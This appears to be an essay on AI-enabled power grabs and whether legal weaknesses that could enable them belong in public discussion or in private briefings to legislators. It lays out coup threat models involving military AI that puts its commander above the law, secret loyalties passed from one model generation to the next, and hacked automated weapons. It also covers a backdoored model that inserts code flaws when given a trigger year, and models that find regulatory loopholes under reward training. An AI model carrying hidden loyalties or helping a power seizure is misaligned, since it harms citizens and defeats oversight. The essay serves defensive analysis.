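# Whether the Public Must Understand AI-Enabled Power Grabs Before the Law Can Guard Against Them

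## What an AI-enabled power grab is and what the law could do about it

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure of political control by one person or a small group, using advanced artificial intelligence to do what once required many people's cooperation. No case is known. The idea draws on older research about military coups and about elected leaders who dismantle democracy from within. A small number of AI researchers now study it as a distinct danger and have proposed legal protections, but how well these work may depend on who understands the danger. A legislature is unlikely to fix a weakness it has never heard of, but explaining the weakness in public also informs the people who might exploit it.

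The fullest account of the threat is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report that Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published that April. It is about AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The researchers stressed that such AI was far beyond what existed when they wrote.

### Why rulers have needed other people

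Even a dictator cannot collect every tax or guard every prison alone. Rulers need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The next official in line dismissed him, but the refusals made it impossible to do so quietly.

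Plotters may need very few people at the outset. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) by 60 troops, and one in Ghana in 1981 by ten soldiers. Such groups need everyone else to stand aside. In an interview on episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the army is behind them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. After that they still have to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it handed power back.

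AI could end this dependence. A ruler with obedient robot soldiers would not have to worry that the army might refuse to fire on a crowd, or fear a general strike if AI systems could run ministries and factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to existing dictators, who need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but would not once AI could do that work.

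The replacement workforce could be enormous. Davidson and colleagues assume that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computers capable of about 10²³ operations a second, and that a human brain does the equivalent of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI gets as much out of each operation as a brain does, which is a large assumption, those computers could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. Even the low end of this very wide range would be a million tireless workers who answer to whoever controls the computers.

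States have reason to automate their armies whatever their leaders intend, because human soldiers may lose to a faster automated force. Some companies also make a moral case for this. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* quotes a co-founder of Foundation, a company committed to making AI-directed robot soldiers, who sees a "moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers".

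### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make it easier to seize power. The most visible is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. In one of their scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a stand-off with a rival country. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders as a result, although nobody involved set out to prepare a coup.

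The researchers also worry about secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions deliberately built into an AI system to serve one person or group. Suppose AI systems do most of the research at an AI company, and an executive tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model helps design its successor and passes the loyalty on, as does each model after it. Years later, defence contractors use the company's models to design drones for the army, and the models pass the loyalty on to the drones, even though no soldier or contractor has done anything wrong.

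Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have shown a crude version of such hidden behaviour. They trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on global risks, Davidson called this only a loose analogue of a secret loyalty. He thought that testers who tried enough inputs would probably have caught a hidden agenda in the models of the time. More open kinds of bias also fall well short of a secret loyalty. Finke and Casper (2026) found in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems play down their own makers' controversies, but outsiders could evidently detect this bias.

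The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's. Rising costs already limit the number of leading developers, and a government might merge them into one project for security reasons. Automated research could widen the gap further. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A rival four months behind would then be years behind in ability. The chief executive of a leading company might also demand unmonitored use of models that other employees cannot use. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if the executive diverted 1% of the company's computing power to plotting, it would be like having a million capable people work on the plot. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,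 applies this concern to the AI model Claude Mythos, particularly the danger that someone with superior hacking tools could capture or disable automated weapons.

Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely perpetrators. They do not say how many such people would want to seize a country. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the perpetrator starts out wanting more ordinary influence and considers total control only late, when it is within easy reach. If they are right, a modest barrier could stop someone who never set out to be a dictator by keeping that opportunity from arising.

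### Three routes to control of a state

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI could strengthen three old ways of taking power. One is the military coup, in which the plotter captures forces that already exist. Automated forces might obey him because their designers told them to obey whoever holds his office, because they are secretly loyal to him, or because he has hacked them. He would not need to control all of them, just as a coup in Ghana once needed only ten soldiers.

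A leader could also seize power by winning an election and then removing the checks on his own power, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán did in Hungary. AI could help such a leader to campaign, to replace reluctant officials, and to use legal powers that governments have never had the staff to use in full. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, expects AI to bring near-perfect automated enforcement of laws, along with broad new emergency powers for the president. Davidson concedes that this route would be slow in the United States, because amending the Constitution takes large majorities in Congress and among the states, and senators serve six-year terms. He thinks a leader might go only part of the way by this route, then push through careless automation of the military and finish with a coup.

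The third possibility is that someone builds a new armed force. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that automates its own research, then other industries, and acquires a vast number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of small drones. This route requires the most capable technology, but it doesn't depend on the state having already automated its own military.

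### How likely is it?

Davidson said on AXRP that if he had to pick a number for the risk to the United States, it would be 10%, "but it's very made up". He expects a handful of companies to control extremely powerful AI, with few effective checks on the people who run them. He was less sure that someone would decide to do something as egregious as building in a secret loyalty, and that the plan would then work. He gave each of these steps about 40%, which multiplies to 16%, and treated that as roughly the same as 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since a company or a president might attempt it. On 80,000 Hours he declined to give a percentage, but said he would not be confident in a figure below 1%.

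We can learn little from an estimate that shifts this easily, except that Davidson, one of the people who have studied the problem most closely, does not think the risk is negligible. His reasons for optimism are more useful. He thinks a power grab probably will not happen, because many people hold some power today, they can see the danger coming, and nearly all of them would lose by it. That argument holds only if those people do see the danger coming.

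### Where the law relies on people

A political vulnerability is a gap or ambiguity in laws or institutions that someone could use to take or keep power illegitimately. The American rules on military obedience may contain one. US courts presume that military orders are lawful and, as Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) explains, have accepted disobedience only when an order is clearly unlawful. This leaves soldiers little room to refuse, but an order to storm the legislature should be clearly unlawful, and Davidson expects that American troops would refuse it. The law can therefore give the president very wide command over the armed forces, with soldiers' refusal as the safeguard against the worst orders.

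Now suppose that the army replaces those soldiers with machines. A drone has no conscience and no legal duty to refuse, and the military has always treated its equipment as something that does what the operator wants. Davidson suggested on AXRP that under current law it might be completely legal to program military robots just to follow the commander in chief. If so, the most important limit on the commander in chief's control of the army would disappear without anyone repealing or breaking a law. Davidson lists the legal position of automated forces among the questions that still need research. Legal scholars have begun to ask what should replace the soldier's judgment. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* considers whether a military machine should refuse a manifestly unlawful command.

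Civilian government has the same weakness. DiNapoli (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, quotes Rozenshtein's view that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) warn in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that the executive branch's use of advanced AI threatens the rule of law, and that this threat has received too little attention.

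Telling AI systems to obey the law would help, but only as far as the law is sound. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader might justify a coup with a technical loophole that an AI system trained on the letter of the law would accept, even though no human officer would take it seriously. The leader could also use powerful AI to search for such a loophole.

### Safeguards and the people who would have to act

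An institutional safeguard is a legal rule or body that makes a power grab harder, such as a limit on emergency powers or a duty to audit military AI. Davidson and colleagues address many of their proposals to "governments" in general. In the United States, the work would divide roughly as follows.

| Safeguard | Legislators | Courts | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and military AI must follow the law, even against its operator's orders | Write the duty into statutes and purchasing rules | Decide what the law requires when officials disagree | Punish a leader who demands personal obedience from machines |
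| No single person may direct enough automated forces to stage a coup | Require several people to approve major orders | Block unlawful orders, if a statute gives them a veto | Punish a leader who bypasses shared command, if secrecy lets them find out |
| Military AI must come from several independent developers | Set the rule and withhold money from projects that break it | Hear disputes over contracts | Little direct role |
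| Independent auditors must check AI models for secret loyalties | Require audits and guarantee access to training data and code | Compel a company that refuses access | Oppose candidates who would weaken the audits |
| AI companies must disclose what their models can do, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers | Pass the duties and demand information for all major parties | Penalise concealment and retaliation | Act on what comes to light |
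| Government AI may not serve a party's interests | Ban partisan use and set up oversight | Stop its use against opponents | Vote out a government that breaks the ban |

Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors who could see a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. If a statute required "an audit" but let the company decide what the auditors could see, the audit might find nothing.

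The duty to follow the law comes from a proposal by O'Keefe and others, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates. AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve the people they work for, much as a human employee remains bound by the law. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, observed that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and asked whether machines that always enforce the law might make a country too rigid. Davidson agreed that this was a risk. He also saw a danger in machines that simply defer to the Supreme Court, since they would help the judges if the judges themselves attempted a coup.

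A company can adopt some of these protections without legislation by writing them into its contracts with the government or its model spec, the document that sets out how its AI should behave. Davidson and colleagues note that company policies are easier to adopt than laws but also easier to remove. A single chief executive could adopt a good rule and drop it a week later. A durable law needs a majority of legislators to pass it, judges who understand what it guards against, and enough voters who care when a president evades it. Can a country build these safeguards if only a few people know why it needs them?

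## The case for openness: laws cannot be repaired in secret

Advocates of openness argue that people should discuss political vulnerabilities in public because repairing them requires public understanding. Computer security experts have had a similar debate for decades over whether to publish the weaknesses they find. Those who favour publishing cite a rule from the age of the telegraph.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

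In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. The French army was then using a code dictionary, which replaced words and phrases with numbers or groups of letters. Anyone who got hold of the dictionary could read the messages. Kerckhoffs called this need for secrecy the main defect of all the army's systems. He listed six requirements for a military cipher. One of them, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

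He used "system" to mean the tables, dictionaries and machines that people use to encipher messages. The key is a separate, short piece of information that sender and receiver agree on and can change when they like. In a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, the system is the rule about moving letters and the key is the number of places, which is the only part the enemy must not know.

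In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon made this a formal assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, T₁ to Tₘ, each of which turns a message M into a cryptogram E = TᵢM. The key is the value of i. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows all the transformations and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key the sender chose. Secrecy therefore depends on the sender having more than one transformation to choose from, because if there were only one, the enemy could reverse it and read the message.

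Shannon assumed that the enemy knows which cipher system is in use, and he expected readers to object that real codebreakers often don't. He answered that a codebreaker who is unsure which of three kinds of cipher the sender used can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key, so the assumption concedes less to the enemy than it seems to. He also thought it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because an enemy will eventually find out how any system works.

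### Why designs do not stay secret

Kerckhoffs expected the enemy to learn the system, even if no clerk was corrupt, because too many people needed it. If every officer carried a code book, the enemy might capture one in any engagement, so the army could safely give the book only to its top commanders. Theft was also a danger. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns.

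An enemy can also work out a cipher system without stealing anything. Kerckhoffs tells how, one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch reached the French war ministry while the official who handled ciphers was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try to read the dispatch without it. His son succeeded within hours.

The army had trusted such ciphers partly because hardly anyone in France was publishing serious work on breaking them. A leading general had declared a whole class of ciphers practically unreadable, and Kerckhoffs promised in the same article to show how to read the most common one. He wanted the army to accept only a system that military schools could teach openly, pupils could describe to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy. Officers who had learned to break ciphers would also stop making the blunders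 that give keys away. He insisted that exposing his own army's weaknesses did not make him a bad citizen, since France's enemies might exploit them all too easily.

In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2004) made much the same argument about software. Before researchers routinely published bugs, he wrote, companies denied that the bugs existed and did not bother to fix them. He was replying to the US Department of Homeland Security, which had urged regulators to keep reports of large network failures secret in case terrorists used them to choose targets. Schneier thought that capable attackers could find the weak points anyway. Public reports forced telephone companies to improve and let customers compare them. He conceded that secrecy does hide the weak points from less able attackers.

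### From ciphers to constitutions

Applied to politics, the argument has four steps:

1. Statutes and constitutions are already public, so anyone can search them for gaps.
2. The likeliest attackers are insiders, who know the rules better than almost anyone.
3. Repairing a law takes a majority of legislators, reasons that they can give in public, and people who will enforce the new rule afterwards.
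4. Silence about a political vulnerability therefore hides little from attackers and a great deal from the people who would have to repair it.

The claim about repair is the most distinctive part of the argument because it has no counterpart in cryptography. Kerckhoffs had heard that the war ministry was considering replacing its code dictionary. A few officials could have ordered that without telling anyone else why. But a legislator who wants to limit the president's emergency powers has to publish a bill, and opponents will ask what it is for. If she refuses to explain, her colleagues have little reason to defy a president over it. Even if the bill passes, a judge who has never heard of the danger may read the new limit narrowly, and voters may not care if a later government repeals it.

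Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* includes a similar judgement that ambitious changes to how government works are more likely if lawmakers know what is at stake. This is the opinion of people who want those changes, although it is hard to see how the opposite could be true. Some safeguards do not need a legislature. Forethought points out that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States. The department could tighten that directive without much public explanation, but its leaders could also undo the change or rescind the directive whenever they wanted.

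### Do the attackers already know?

The claims about what attackers know are weaker, because a law can be public for a century without anyone noticing what it implies. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) describes a case from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that this rule, combined with other countries' citizenship laws, disqualified sitting members. The deputy prime minister lost his post, and the crisis threatened the government's majority and took about 18 months to resolve.

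Those politicians were insiders with every reason to check whether they were eligible for their own jobs, and they evidently missed the problem. A would-be autocrat could miss a gap in the law just as easily, and someone who describes it in public might give him the idea. This matters more if Davidson and colleagues are right that a typical perpetrator would start out with more ordinary ambitions, because such a person may know the constitution well without ever having searched it for weaknesses to exploit.

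AI is making it easier to find flaws in the law that everyone has overlooked. When Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to plant serious flaws in real legislation, the best of the six AI models they tested in 2025 identified them with only 10% accuracy. More recent research suggests that a model can find loopholes even when nobody asks it to. For *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues collected 32 real sets of regulations whose loopholes the authorities had since closed. They removed the corrections and gave the old rules to an AI model that anyone can download.

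The model's task was to write strategies that scored well under the rules. A simulator calculated each strategy's results, and training rewarded the model for better results. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it, and the model had to try something else. By the end, the model had rediscovered about 61% of the historical loopholes.

Drawing many answers from the same model without any further training found about 54%, so most of the ability was there already. The loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, and the model may have seen some of them in its original training. The rules also covered subjects such as finance and healthcare, which are very different from military command. Still, the statute book is public and the model is free, so a plotter could search for loopholes at home without telling anyone. A defender could do the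 same, but would then have to persuade a legislature to close them.

Schneier expects something similar to happen with tax law. In Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), he writes that he is confident the major investment banks are already secretly using AI to look for tax loopholes. He offers no evidence, but the incentive is obvious. If he is right, keeping quiet about legal weaknesses will offer less and less protection, because attackers will no longer need a clever lawyer to find them.

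An important exception to the claim that the rules are public is that the rules that will govern military AI may well be secret. Forethought notes that governments often classify their military and intelligence work, that legislatures often lack access to it, and that contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data about how the government uses their systems. A commander can know the rules in this area while the legislature does not, which makes military AI the best example in the case for openness.

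### Military AI with two masters

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson explained why model specs should be public, using the example of a military AI that must obey both the president and the law but has no rule for which comes first.

Suppose the spec stays secret. Its drafters may not notice any problem, because in everyday use the president's orders are lawful and the two rules agree, so the system passes its tests. Then a president orders the machines to surround the legislature and let nobody in. What they do depends on which rule training happened to instill more strongly. The president might even have found this out beforehand by giving smaller unlawful orders and watching what happened. The legislators could not have run that experiment, because they did not know the rules could conflict.

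Davidson expects that if the government published the spec before deploying the machines, many people would see the missing rule and demand a more explicit one. A constitutional lawyer could write about the omission, and a legislator could raise it at a hearing and propose that the military buy only systems that put the law first. Someone would ask who decides what the law is when the president's lawyers disagree with a court, and what the machines should do in the meantime. Publication lets people argue about these hard questions before the machines have to act, though it does not answer them.

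The same thing could happen inside an AI company. Davidson gives the example of a spec that tells the company's AI to follow the chief executive's instructions, with no exception for instructions to hack the company's own computers. He thinks such a gap could easily be accidental. He compares publishing the spec to listing the ingredients on food, a modest request that is awkward to refuse.

Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, objected that anyone planning to misuse the AI could publish a false spec. Davidson agreed that publication is not enough, but he thought that a lie would hurt the liar if someone exposed it, and that this risk might deter a merely ambitious executive from plotting at all. A published spec may also go unread, though Davidson hopes that somebody will eventually analyse it thoroughly.

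Foreign enemies could also read a published spec. If they learned exactly when a drone must hold its fire, they could arrange to meet those conditions. A government might therefore publish the rules about obedience and domestic use but withhold battlefield tactics and the codes that prove an order is genuine. Kerckhoffs drew a similar line between a design that everyone may study and a key that stays secret.

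### Who would demand a repair?

Davidson's larger argument is that the many people who stand to lose from a power grab can demand better safeguards while power is still widely distributed, if they understand what AI can do, what the risks are and how inadequate current protections may be. He told 80,000 Hours that transparency would be his top request of elected leaders. A president could order some of it, and a legislature could require more. Members of Congress can also subpoena information relevant to lawmaking, such as whether anyone has tried to get a secret loyalty past a company's inspectors.

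This is a prediction that people will act on their interests once they see them, and people often don't. It also applies only for a limited time. Soldiers and officials can insist on safeguards while the state needs them, but they will have much less bargaining power once machines can do their work. Davidson himself does not think raising awareness is always good, because the subject could become polarised.

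Forethought adds that takeovers typically require secrecy, since too many people would object if they knew, and that a better-informed society should therefore be harder to take over. This argument is mostly about exposing a plot, and people can know that a law has a gap without knowing that somebody is about to use it. Even people who know both may not dare to resist without common knowledge, the assurance that others know too.

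In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. A plan to seize power through a loophole fails this test, because it would collapse if the plotter announced it. Kant recognized that passing the test does not make a plan just, since someone with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. A ruler with an obedient robot army could do this. The test also does not settle whether a lawyer who discovers a gap in the constitution should publish it, because it applies to plans rather than to individual facts. A government could openly adopt a policy of keeping some weaknesses confidential, just as it openly keeps military secrets.

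Jeremy Bentham came closer to that problem in his essay on political tactics, written a few years before Kant's. He wanted legislatures to publish their proceedings so that the public could watch its representatives and the representatives could learn from the public. But he allowed exceptions, including one for cases where publicity would help an enemy. Supporters of openness and supporters of secrecy could accept Bentham's rule and still disagree about whether a political vulnerability falls under that exception.

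### A constitution has no key

The comparison with ciphers has an obvious weakness, because a constitution contains nothing that its defenders can replace quickly. When correspondents learn that the enemy has their key, they choose another. Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who quote Kerckhoffs often forget he required a replaceable key as well as an open design. In Shannon's terms, a constitution resembles a system with a single transformation, which everyone can read, so it has no secrecy to lose.

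Because laws cannot be repaired in secret, a constitution cannot rely on concealment for its strength. It needs other protections, such as requiring many people to agree before anyone can use force. This supports the case for openness, but the case is weakened because defenders may have no quick remedy when somebody publishes a flaw.

After a political vulnerability is discovered, it can take a very long time to change the law to close it. Schneier contrasts software with tax law. Mozilla used Claude Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed them. Software companies can often issue a correction within days, whereas countries generally take years to amend a tax code, with lobbyists working against the change. Americans have known for decades about the carried interest loophole, which lowers the taxes of some investment managers, but successive administrations have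 failed to close it. Public knowledge of a flaw therefore does not guarantee a repair. A gap in the rules on emergency powers might have no paid lobbyists defending it, but any president who wanted to use it would oppose closing it.

Some experts told Kerckhoffs that a cipher need only resist the enemy for three or four hours, since most wartime orders lose their importance after that. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that an enemy who had broken one message could instantly read any other that used the same key. The experts also said that an army could always change its keys. Kerckhoffs agreed that armies must be able to do this, but warned commanders not to count on it in the confusion of a long campaign. Ciphers and constitutions therefore differ less in practice than in theory, although changing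 a key in wartime is still far easier than amending a constitution.

Kerckhoffs's principle advises designers to assume that the enemy will learn the system, and to build it to withstand that. Drafters of a new law on military AI can follow this advice by refusing to rely on any gap going unnoticed. But the principle doesn't imply that someone who finds a gap in an old law should announce it immediately. Kerckhoffs did publish the flaws of ciphers that were in use, but he was writing about equipment that a ministry could replace.

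Public discussion can, though, partly close a legal loophole before any legislature votes, whereas announcing a flaw in a cipher leaves the cipher as weak as before. A loophole works only if enough people treat the plotter's reading of the law as valid, and an officer is less likely to go along with that reading if lawyers have already discussed it in public and rejected it. This benefit would shrink as machines replaced officers, unless developers had settled the question in the machines' instructions.

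### What obscurity can still do

Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity" in the early 1990s, but later thought that people had taken it too far. His 2008 post *Security Through Obscurity*, published by CERIAS, the university's security research centre, argues that one purpose of security is to make an attacker work harder, and that hiding how a system works does this. An attacker who has to probe a hidden system may also set off an alarm. Most systems contain flaws that no attacker has found yet, and Spafford believed that many of these endanger the public only when someone publishes them with instructions for exploiting them.

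This objection is serious, and the Australian example supports it, because a flaw that nobody noticed for more than a century did little harm in that time. However, Spafford's two benefits do not apply equally well to law. Obscurity forces a plotter to spend effort on legal research, but AI is making that research easier. The chance that the plotter will raise an alarm mostly disappears, because anyone can study a statute without leaving a trace. A leader who has to ask government lawyers for an opinion still runs that risk, since one of them might talk.

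Nobody can measure how much protection silence gives, either. In a comment on Spafford's post, Ed Felten pointed out that one can calculate the odds of guessing a random key but not the odds of guessing a hidden design. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so a single blind guess will almost certainly fail. Codebreakers do far better than blind guessing because some letters are much more common than others, but they can estimate that advantage too. Nobody can calculate the chance that a president's lawyers will overlook a gap in the emergency laws, so a legislature that relies on their overlooking it cannot know how large a risk it is taking.

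Simson Garfinkel, who had written a book on computer security with Spafford, commented that published code is safer only if people examine it, find the flaws and get them fixed. Likewise, a pamphlet describing a constitutional loophole could be worse than silence if the public ignores it, because the only person who reads it closely might be someone who wants to exploit the loophole.

Spafford concluded that secrecy should never be the main protection. Attempts to keep a known flaw secret indefinitely generally fail, especially against determined opponents. He recommended building systems with several layers of defence, so that a flaw does limited damage if it becomes public before anyone has fixed it. In a state with such layers, a president who found a loophole in the emergency laws would still need a court's approval, or would still face machines that refuse unlawful orders. His position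 allows a period of silence while somebody works on a repair. A software company can use that time to write a correction, but a country would have to prepare legislation, and some legislators and officials would need to know why.

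## The case for briefing defenders in private

Someone who discovers a political vulnerability can tell a few legislators, judges and officials who are able to help repair it, without yet telling the public. Supporters of private briefing think this brings most of the benefits of openness with much less risk. They fear that publication would teach a would-be usurper something he did not know and turn a danger to everyone into a partisan dispute. They also doubt that repairing the vulnerability requires many informed people.

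Private briefing also keeps other options open. A researcher who briefs ten legislators this year can still publish next year if they do nothing. The gap in the law remains in the meantime, but a failed briefing is easier to correct than a harmful article, which readers can't be made to forget.

### What a would-be usurper could learn

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. The dangerous information may be a detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or just a general idea. Skilled physicists who heard only that nuclear fission could power a bomb might have worked out the rest themselves.

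Bostrom argues that drawing attention to a known fact can add to the risk of harm, which he calls an attention hazard. This applies to gaps in the law even though, as advocates of openness point out, statutes are already public. An attacker has to search among many ways to do harm for the one that suits him best. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election would have to search thousands of pages of election law, emergency law and military regulations, most of them useless to him. If constitutional lawyers published a list of the ten most dangerous gaps, they would have done that search for him. Bostrom observes that the better defenders become at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary.

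Bostrom catalogued such harms but did not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of information. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. In the 1980s the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom considers rather dull, and it became a bestseller. A government that tried to suppress an article about a constitutional loophole might likewise draw attention to it. Private briefing is therefore most promising for gaps that nobody has written about yet.

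### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared misuse. Critics replied with the usual arguments for publishing software flaws. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether those arguments hold in other fields. They concluded that the answer depends on who can use the knowledge and how easily defenders can respond.

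Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the information anyway or could not use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Publication helps defenders most if they did not already know about the problem, if it leads more people to work on a solution, and if a good solution exists that can spread easily.

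Nearly all of these factors favor publishing software flaws. A fix is quick to write, usually removes the flaw completely, and installs automatically on many computers. Flaws are also easy enough to find that attackers may well discover them without help. Publication therefore often improves security, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix.

Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system by hand in each building, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. Weaknesses in society can be even harder to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice,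 which is too useful to give up and too widespread to change quickly. The two researchers tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

Their analysis was not about constitutions and fits them awkwardly. A new statute applies to the whole country at once, so spreading a legal fix is easy compared with replacing locks, but passing the statute is hard. Some legal gaps, like the habit of trusting a familiar voice, also come with something useful. A president can abuse broad emergency powers but can also use them to respond quickly to a flood or an invasion, so a legislature cannot simply delete them.

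The Goldilocks zone is easier to apply to politics. Most readers of an article about emergency powers couldn't use it because they hold no office. A president with a large legal staff might find a gap in the law without help. Publication would most help the people in between, such as a defence minister or a general, who may have enough power to exploit a gap but have never looked for one. AI is making this group smaller, since a model that can rediscover old loopholes in published rules could do the research for them. Even so, Shevlane and Dafoe warn against thinking only about the most capable attackers. Even if one president could find a gap alone, a dozen other people who could use it may not know about it.

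They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They argue that a researcher should ask what decision she would want everyone in her field to make. If every constitutional lawyer published every gap because another lawyer was bound to, attackers would learn about all the gaps early.

Shevlane and Dafoe considered only how publication affects security. They left out its other benefits, such as greater civilian control over science, which they said might outweigh the harm. The omission matters more for law, because citizens have a strong claim to know how someone could seize their government. The analysis also allows compromise, since disclosure can vary in content, audience and timing. A lawyer could publish a draft safeguard and an argument for it, but share her step-by-step account of how a president might exploit current law only with a legislative committee.

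### When a shared worry becomes a partisan one

At the end of his April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson explained how listeners could help prevent power grabs. He said raising awareness is "unambiguously good" for some causes, but he did not think this was one of them, because the subject could become polarised. Earlier he had said he feared a slide into everyone pointing fingers at specific individuals. It is easy to unite people behind keeping humanity in control of AI, but harder when the danger is a human being, because listeners will want to know which one. He advised anyone speaking prominently about the risk to avoid polarising language and not to single people out.

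Suppose a campaign warns that the sitting president could use a gap in the emergency laws to stay in power. The president's party takes this as an accusation against its leader and votes against closing the gap. Four years later the other party holds the presidency and the parties swap sides, so a safeguard that would have protected both never passes. Partisan anger could also make a power grab more likely. According to Davidson, when elected leaders dismantle democracy, the process normally starts with political turmoil and polarisation.

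In a private meeting, legislators can admit that their own side's president might be dangerous without giving their opponents a slogan. Some evidence suggests that people speak more freely when nobody will publish what they say. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. After the committee decided to publish detailed transcripts of its meetings, members voiced fewer dissenting opinions, and the quality of debate seemed to fall. Politicians may have even more reason than central bankers to perform for an audience, because they have to win elections, but they also have more reason to leak what is said in private.

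A leak could leave the issue more polarised than an open debate would have. If the president's supporters learned that selected legislators had been meeting in secret to discuss limiting his powers, many would see a plot. Davidson's warning is mainly about how people talk about the danger, and it is not an argument for secrecy. He thinks people of all parties could agree to develop AI in a way that maintains democracy and respects the Constitution. He suggests defending the same safeguards on other grounds, and he still wants broad transparency.

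80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide to the problem for people choosing careers, also warns that efforts to prevent a power grab could provoke opposition from those who stand to gain from one, or give ideas to people who want power. If these efforts lead everyone to believe that everyone else is trying to take control, some people may try to take it first.

Bostrom's account of social norms helps explain how a scramble could begin. In a society with little corruption, people do well by being honest and trusting others, but in a very corrupt one, honest people get taken advantage of. What each person does depends on what she expects of others, so even true information can make everyone behave worse if it changes those expectations. A general who had assumed that his rivals would respect an election might start making preparations after reading that three of them could overturn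 it. A private briefing would spare most of the country this suspicion, but it could create the same suspicion among the people briefed, who would be unusually well placed to act on it.

80,000 Hours gives no example of an effort that has backfired in these ways, so they remain conjectures. It does not treat them as reasons for silence, and its guide publicly describes several routes to extreme power, including a fictional scenario set from 2029 to 2035. The guide advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, and suggests calmer wording, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". It also recommends work that a power-seeker would struggle to misuse. Someone planning a coup would learn more from a detailed analysis of how coups succeed than from a better method of auditing AI models.

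### How few people need to know?

Supporters of private briefing can borrow a proposal Davidson made about access to AI. Wiblin, his interviewer, pointed out that spreading powerful AI widely to prevent a power grab might make other misuse easier. Davidson answered that developers could decide who needs each ability. They might give their best AI for political strategy to 100 of their own employees, to 100 members of each party in Congress, and to people in the executive, the intelligence services and the judiciary. That might preserve the checks on political power without a public release. Hacking abilities could go to the military for defensive use, to several of the developers' own teams and to a few other key organisations. Davidson would fully restrict help with biological weapons.

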